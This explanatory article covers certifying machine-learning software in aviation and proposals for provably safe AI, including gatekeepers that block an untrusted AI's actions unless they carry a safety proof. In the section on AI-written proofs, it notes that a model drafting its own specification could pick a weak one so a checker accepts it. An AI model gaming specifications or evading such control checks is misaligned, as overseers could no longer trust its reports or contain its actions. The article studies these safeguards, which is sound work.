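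They also considered redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours. Testers could measure how often each version fails, but not whether the failures are independent. The three versions together fail about three times in 100,000 hours. If one in a thousand of those failures also affected a second version, the majority would be wrong about three times in 100 million hours, 30 times the limit. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same data could easily share mistakes too.

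This argument assumes that the only evidence is the program's behaviour in tests. It does not rule out confidence based on how people designed the program or on what they have proved about it.

### How a proof earns credit

Aviation software standards therefore do not ask developers to measure a failure rate. The main standard, DO-178C, came out in 2011 from RTCA, an American standards body, and from its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls it ED-12C. It sets a list of objectives, and the list grows with the harm that a failure could do. The limits below come from separate rules for whole aircraft systems, and the test times use the calculation above:

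| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit for the system | Failure-free testing needed on 1,000 computers | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | 525 years | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 5 years | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 19 days | 62 |

Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives, and level E has none.

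Much of DO-178C concerns tracing. Developers refine high-level requirements into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They must be able to link each piece of code to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

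At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program advises shutting down engine 1 if its oil pressure is low and engine 2 is working. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, allows proofs to replace some of the reviews and tests. To check that the adviser never recommends shutting down engine 1 when engine 2 has failed, a tester would normally write a set of normal and abnormal cases. Under DO-333, the developer can prove the requirement for all inputs instead, on several conditions:

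- The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning.
- The developer must justify the claim that the method is sound.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption.
- If the proof is about source code, the developer must show that it still holds for the compiled program.

These conditions address many of the objections from the 1980s. Fetzer argued that a proof cannot establish anything certain about a physical machine, and DO-333 still requires some tests on the actual computer. Another condition covers compilation, the step for which Leroy and colleagues built CompCert. Developers may also have to qualify the proof tool by supplying evidence that it works. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests for software on its A380 airliner, under the previous version of the standard.

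Tests also reveal unintended code, which a proof of one requirement does not. Developers who replace the tests must therefore show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. This is very difficult for a neural network.

### Tracing what a machine has learned

A conventional program that finds a runway in a camera image might have low-level requirements to detect long straight edges, pair the ones that converge, and reject pairs of the wrong width. A reviewer can ask why each step is there and find the code that performs it. A trained network has the same high-level requirement, but it has perhaps a million weights in place of those steps, and no requirement explains why a given weight is 0.37 and not 0.38.

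SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked with EUROCAE on this problem since 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) analysed why developers could not reliably apply the existing standards to AI. According to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the main difficulty is that a machine produces the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design directly to the function it serves, whereas people design conventional software for other people to understand.

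Measuring which code the tests run does not help much either, because the code for a ReLU network repeats the same multiplications, additions and comparisons, and a single image may run nearly every line. A developer can prove that this code computes exactly what the trained model specifies, but that does not show that the model does the job it is supposed to do.

The expert-system developers of the 1980s could have written the missing design documents, and some did once NASA asked. A neural network's developers have no such documents to write, so regulators have had to look for other evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA proposed moving much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process, and that it regarded the main challenge as guaranteeing adequate performance on data the model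 had never seen.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws the process for learned components as a W. Developers specify the learned component and the conditions it will meet in service, collect data that represent those conditions, train the model and verify it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the converted model may behave differently.

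Data can replace only part of a detailed design. Suppose the runway network makes no serious error on 10,000 independent test images. By the same reasoning as before, its error rate is probably below about 4.6 in 10,000. This estimate holds only if the test images resemble those the network will process in service. If the airline later flies to an airport with snow on the runway, the estimate may be meaningless. An engineer writing conventional requirements would have had to consider snow, but might also have forgotten it.

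### Rules and standards in 2026

EASA has gone furthest in writing this down, in concept papers that give developers objectives to meet. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describes their history. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or makes decisions under their oversight. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) explains that the new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, the kind of program NASA wanted to certify in the 1980s.

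The concept papers are not law, but on 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, under which aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for each part of aviation.

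The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan rather than a set of requirements. It favours introducing AI gradually, beginning with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before deployment from those that keep learning in service. The latter are much harder to approve because the software may have changed since the regulator examined it.

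The FAA also funded work by Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE, who applied an approach called Overarching Properties to an AI system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. Under this approach, the developer argues that the specification captures what people want, that the system meets the specification, and that anything else the system does is harmless. These three claims replace a long list of process objectives. The first is validation and the second is verification. For a network, the third is probably the hardest to support, since nobody can list everything else the network does.

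The joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is meant to provide an accepted process. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the August 2025 draft covered only models that are trained on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and do not change after deployment. It excluded software above level C. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and EUROCAE now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

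The draft treats safety in machine learning largely as performance above a threshold with an accepted rate of error, an approach that depends heavily on the restriction to level C. For a major failure, a thousand computers could in principle test for that rate in 19 days, provided the simulation resembled real flying. No test could establish the rate required for a catastrophic failure, and the committee has so far left out functions that could cause one.

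These documents tell developers what to demonstrate but say much less about how to demonstrate it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Regulators are now asking for the evidence, which partly breaks the circle Green and Keyes described, but developers still can't be sure in advance that a particular proof or test will satisfy regulators.

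### Proofs about a bearing

In a joint study that ended in April 2023, EASA and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff would use the estimate on the ground. If the estimate is too high, a worn bearing may stay in service, and if it is too low, the airline replaces a good one.

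Nobody can write a formula for a bearing's exact remaining life, but engineers know some things that any sensible estimate must satisfy. Collins turned several into mathematical properties, and has also contributed three networks and three kinds of property to the annual verification competition. Let f(x) be the estimated life for sensor readings x:

- Stability: if no reading changes by more than δ, the estimate changes by at most ε. In symbols, whenever |x′ − x| ≤ δ for each reading, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.
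- Monotonicity: if a reading that indicates wear goes up and the others stay the same, the estimate does not go up.
- Expected range: if the readings lie within stated limits, so does the estimate.

A verifier can check each of these with the methods used for collision avoidance. Monotonicity is a particularly good specification because it follows from the physics of wear and holds regardless of the training data. It also rules out errors that average accuracy can hide, such as a network predicting that a bearing is in better condition as it starts to vibrate badly.

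EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help show that a learned model is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour, and so can support several of the agency's certification objectives. The study demonstrated these methods on a network for a maintenance tool, but did not approve the network for use.

Most of the case for approval also had to rest on evidence other than the proofs. A network that predicted 500 hours of remaining life for every bearing would be stable and would never predict a longer life as wear increased, whether or not its estimates were accurate. To show that the estimates are accurate, developers need records from real bearings, including enough that failed, and statistical evidence that the records represent the bearings in service. They also have to check the sensors and the software on the final computer. EASA said the verification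 tools also needed more development before they could handle models with many inputs.

EASA passed the results to a larger research project on approving machine learning, run by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA (2024) lists the project's subjects as the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. Formal methods are most directly relevant to robustness.

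### What regulators have approved

Some applicants have already taken learned software to a regulator. EASA reports that certification projects are using its concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for a product with features the existing rules do not cover. This does not show that any of the projects has finished the process. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of EASA or the FAA approving a learned component for a function that a certified civil aircraft depends on for safety.

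Research aircraft have flown with such components. In the 2000s NASA tested neural networks in the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter, with test pilots on board. Permission for flights like these depends on limits and safeguards around the experiment, so it sets little precedent for software that airlines would use every day.

Approval should be easier where something else checks the network's answers. EASA proposes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. A network that flags possible cracks in photographs of an engine could be exempt if an inspector also examined every photograph, though it would then save the inspector little time. If the inspector examined only the flagged photographs, nobody would check for cracks the network had missed, so it would need its own evidence of reliability.

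The functions that manufacturers most want from machine learning are often hard to check in this way. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. If a neural network locates a runway in camera images taken through fog, the pilot may be unable to see whether it is right. A conventional program could compare the reported position with satellite navigation and reject it if the two differed widely. Developers could trace and prove that program under the existing standards. But the check would not work if the satellite signal failed, which is one of the situations in which an aircraft would most need the camera.

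## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems far more general than a runway finder, even for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, which the aviation committee left out. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling machines more intelligent than people. They reasoned that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation, so people would not have to trust or even understand the machine that wrote it.

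Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a stated specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. They wanted to build the same check into hardware, so that a graphics processor would run only programs with a valid proof. They imagined terrorists who use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before doing anything. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would write most of the programs and proofs.

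In "Provably Safe Systems" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then using other AI tools to turn these into ordinary code with a proof that it meets its specification. They did not expect to prove much about large networks themselves, which they thought too messy inside. So far, converting networks into code has worked only on a small scale. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues converted small trained networks into Python programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model.

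### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A broader proposal followed from 17 researchers, among them Tegmark, Omohundro, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team and Sanjit Seshia. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that combines three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
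- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model connects an output, such as an advisory, to an outcome, such as a collision. The proofs about ACAS Xu's single decisions had no such model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

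| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for a few limited properties | Test templates filled in at random |
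| 4 | Models proved consistent with physics | Logic, with networks recognising some concepts | Automated attacks on inputs |
| 5 | None needed: the specification covers every possible world | Assembled by AI from parts that people have audited | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Tests that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
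| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains untested |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 would address De Millo and colleagues' complaint about proofs nobody reads, but Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check one. A single system can mix levels, for instance by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a much rougher model of the people around it.

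### A cart that must show it can stop

The proposal applies regardless of how the AI was trained. An AI that nobody understands can suggest an action, and a separate program, often called a gatekeeper, blocks the action unless it comes with a proof of safety. Rushby had considered the same arrangement for aircraft loading plans.

Suppose an AI drives a warehouse cart towards a wall. Once a second, it proposes a change to the cart's speed. The specification is that the cart never hits the wall. In the world model, the cart responds exactly to commands and its brakes can slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, so a cart moving at speed v can stop within v²/4 metres.

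It is not enough to check that the cart will miss the wall during the next second, because by then it may be going too fast to stop. So each proposal must carry a certificate, a plan for braking to a halt afterwards that fits in the distance left. If d′ and v′ are the distance and speed after the proposed second, the gatekeeper checks that

d′ ≥ v′²/4.

Here are three possible proposals when the cart is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second:

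| Proposal | Speed after one second | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 1 m/s | 5 m/s | 5.5 m | 6.25 m | Reject |
| Keep the same speed | 4 m/s | 6 m | 4 m | Accept |
| Brake | 2 m/s | 7 m | 1 m | Accept |

When the gatekeeper rejects a proposal, a simple backup controller brakes. The safety proof is by induction, like the one for the grocery bags. Suppose the cart can stop in time now. If the gatekeeper accepts a proposal, it has checked that the cart will still be able to stop in time afterward. If it rejects the proposal, the cart is already braking. So a cart that can stop in time at the start never hits the wall, even if the AI is trying to crash it.

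For a power grid, nobody can simply write down a formula that serves the same purpose as v²/4. *Safeguarded AI*, a plan Ammann published in May 2026, proposes training a neural network to find one. The search may be long and unreliable, but a small trusted program can check the resulting certificate, which should take much less computation than finding it. If the certificate is itself a neural network, though, checking it is limited by the size of network that verifiers can handle, which VNN-COMP measures.

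### People, biology and the limits of a model

If the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes work only half as well, the cart in the second row of the table needs 8 metres to stop but has only 6. It hits the wall at 2 metres per second even though its certificate is valid. Smith had made the same point about missile defence.

For a cart, engineers can assume the wettest floor and accept a lower speed limit. With 6 metres left, the limit falls from about 4.9 to 3.5 metres per second. The proposals for general AI involve systems that are much harder to model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He was puzzled that leading advocates of proof had mostly dismissed limits that working engineers had understood for decades. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,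 Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared asking for a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry anticipated much of this in 2016, when they listed five challenges for verified AI: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building verification tools that scale, and designing systems to be correct from the start. Seshia later joined the 2024 proposal.

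Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody proves that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is correct, but the bound decays quickly. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guarantee is about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, and for very small values that would require more testing than anyone can do, which is the problem Butler and Finelli identified.

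Another reply is that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can find it partly by trial and error, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every route to harm.

Proponents also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. This is an advantage because other people can then criticise the assumptions. But testing a system in its real setting also has an advantage, because the test includes conditions that nobody may have thought of, such as a wet floor.

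Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both accurate and readable, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest that, rather than predict what people will do, the model should list everything they might do, and the verifier should have to show that the system is safe in every case.

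This works for the cart. Suppose a worker may walk towards it at up to 2 metres per second. The cart takes two seconds to stop from 4 metres per second, during which the worker could cover 4 metres, so it needs 8 metres of clear floor instead of 4. But if a worker might step out from behind any shelf, the cart can hardly move. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because a person might do almost anything after reading a message. A verifier that allowed for every possible action would probably never approve a message.

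### Saying what counts as harm

A specification such as "never give harmful advice" needs a definition of harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions based on causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that none is easy to apply in general and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

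Measurable substitutes are easier to write down than the original aim, but they tend to fail because a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy them may find some that have nothing to do with that aim. Learning the specification from people's choices is difficult for a different reason: many sets of preferences can explain the same choices, and in most cases even unlimited data would not identify the right one.

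Ammann suggests limiting how much more likely a harmful outcome is than if the system had done nothing. This avoids blaming the system for harm it had no part in. However, it also means a building controller that does nothing about a fire has done no harm, so the specification would need a separate duty to act.

The most convincing reply is to avoid the general question. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying a whole system rather than its learned parts. The requirement that a car hit nobody can be stated in terms of positions and speeds, whereas nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues add examples that need no definition of harm, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. These are minimum competency requirements in Rushby's sense. They would be valuable,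 though the synthesiser could still make a dangerous pathogen that is not on its list.

### Bad readings and broken hardware

Dickson also argued that complete laws of nature would not be enough, because a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues agree in part, noting that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

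Their remedy is to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know the probabilities, as when a distance sensor has a measured spread of errors, or they may know only a range of possible values. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, and the proof must then hold for every value in the range. If the cart's sensor can be wrong by up to half a metre, the gatekeeper subtracts half a metre from each reading. A monitor can also check for evidence that the model is failing, such as weaker braking than expected, and switch control to the backup.

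A monitor with a backup can deal with ordinary errors, provided the monitor detects them in time and the backup doesn't rely on the same faulty assumption. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware, with sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Someone must still establish that the installed device is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the unsolved problems, because a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use.

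### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan had three technical areas: building the mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs; training AI to use them; and trying out the resulting gatekeepers in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials.

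The first area is the most developed. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, the mathematical study of how structures fit together. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a further £14.2 million was available for software and interfaces. The University of Oxford reported in April 2025 that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees in the applications area.

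In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second area, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills the money was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway.

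ARIA next changed the applications area, dropping a planned second phase for physical systems and moving the focus to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that the agency had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat service, but companies had already made such AI openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

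ARIA says it still believes in the programme's vision, but what it is trying to prove has changed a great deal. The programme originally aimed to place powerful AI behind proofs about its behaviour. It now aims mainly to have AI write proofs about other software, which is closer to seL4 than to guaranteed safe AI, although one aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, offered £20 million. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and proving a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. One of them aims to protect code used on millions of Android devices. A second round of applications closes on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect,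 and the programme ends in late 2027.

Results so far are modest. One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Neither the programme's page nor Ammann's plan reports a working gatekeeper around a powerful AI system.

### Proofs written by AI

Cost had kept formal verification out of most industries. Ammann mentions an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself. ARIA now estimates that the seL4 proof took 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. At that rate, proving a program the size of the toolkit would take about 47 person-years.

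AI has made this objection much weaker. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a test drawn from Metamath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

Proofs about programs have improved as well. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model had to write a program together with whatever proof the checker needed to accept it. ARIA quotes the results for off-the-shelf models:

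| Language | Specifications | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually needs more of them written out, which probably explains part of the gap. The sets of problems also differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. In an older and easier test, the model only has to get an existing Dafny program verified. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on that test rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved since, so all these figures are probably out of date.

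Most benchmark problems are small, self-contained functions. A larger example is zlib, a very widely used compression library. In her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann reports that the team at the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean, and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

As with seL4, people have to trust the proof checker, not whoever found the proof. Ammann suggests proof checkers as a target for ARIA's teams, since people would rely on them much more if AI wrote large numbers of proofs.

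Being able to verify code with little effort does not make neural networks easy to verify. A theorem prover can search for a proof about zlib because people designed zlib in parts, each with a purpose. A language model's weights have no such parts to reason about. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified conventional software could compete with general AI. He welcomes verified tools but does not consider them a substitute for AI safety work.

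### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The zlib theorem would also be true of a program that copied every file without compressing it. It covers only files that the compressor produced, so it does not determine what happens when an attacker sends a damaged or specially made file. Writing the program in Lean prevents some common memory errors, but a full security specification would have to deal with hostile files separately.

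As AI writes more of the proofs, more of the risk lies in the specification. In the benchmark, the models only had to meet specifications supplied by people or earlier datasets. If a model also writes the specification, it can choose a weak one that is easier to meet, and the checker will accept the result. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to help with specifications too, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, so that a person could decide which answer is right. This should catch many mistakes, but not those that both specifications share.

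ARIA warns in its funding call that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit a real attack, and that an assumption may fail once the software is in use. It therefore pays for a team of attackers. The call does not cover attacks that trick employees or exploit misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or leaks through physical side effects. ARIA estimates that attacks on the code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

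### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

Amazon already sells a narrow version of the gatekeeper, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. It previewed the checks in December 2024 and released them generally in August 2025. A company uploads a policy document, such as its rules on parental leave. A language model turns the document into logical rules, which the company's staff can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic, and a solver compares them with the rules.

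Suppose the policy gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for at least 12 months. The natural translation is

full-time and months ≥ 12 → eligible.

An employee writes, "I work full-time and started ten months ago", and the chatbot replies that she is eligible. The solver looks for a situation in which the rule, her facts and the answer are all true. It finds one, because the rule makes some people eligible without excluding everyone else. It also finds a situation in which the rule and her facts are true but the answer is false. The rule and her facts therefore neither prove nor refute the answer.

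The company probably meant that only these employees qualify:

full-time and months ≥ 12 ↔ eligible.

No situation now makes all the statements true, so the solver reports that the answer is invalid. The difference between "if" and "only if" is easy to miss in a long document, and the solver cannot determine which the company intended.

The service can also report, for example, that the facts contradict the policy or that the translation is ambiguous. The customer's program then shows the answer, has the chatbot try again or refers the question to a person. The service does not block answers.

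In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the policy is the specification and the solver is the verifier. There is almost no world model, because the service assumes the employee's statements are true. If she has worked for eight months but says 14, the solver can approve the wrong answer. This is tolerable for leave policies, since the personnel department has the records.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The remaining errors probably come mainly from the language models that translate between English and logic, rather than from the solver's deductions. The service compares several translations of the same text to reduce these errors. In a 2025 paper, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness above 99% for a method of this kind, meaning that when it declared a statement valid, it was almost always right. A checker can achieve that partly by giving no verdict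 on doubtful statements, so a customer also needs to know how often it gives one.

Both figures come from Amazon. An independent test would need policies that Amazon did not choose and answers that specialists had labelled beforehand, and it would have to count errors in translating the policies separately from errors in translating the answers. At 99% accuracy, a company whose chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day could expect about 1,000 wrong verdicts a day. That may be a great improvement on an unchecked chatbot, but a measured error rate does not prove that the chatbot's answers are correct.
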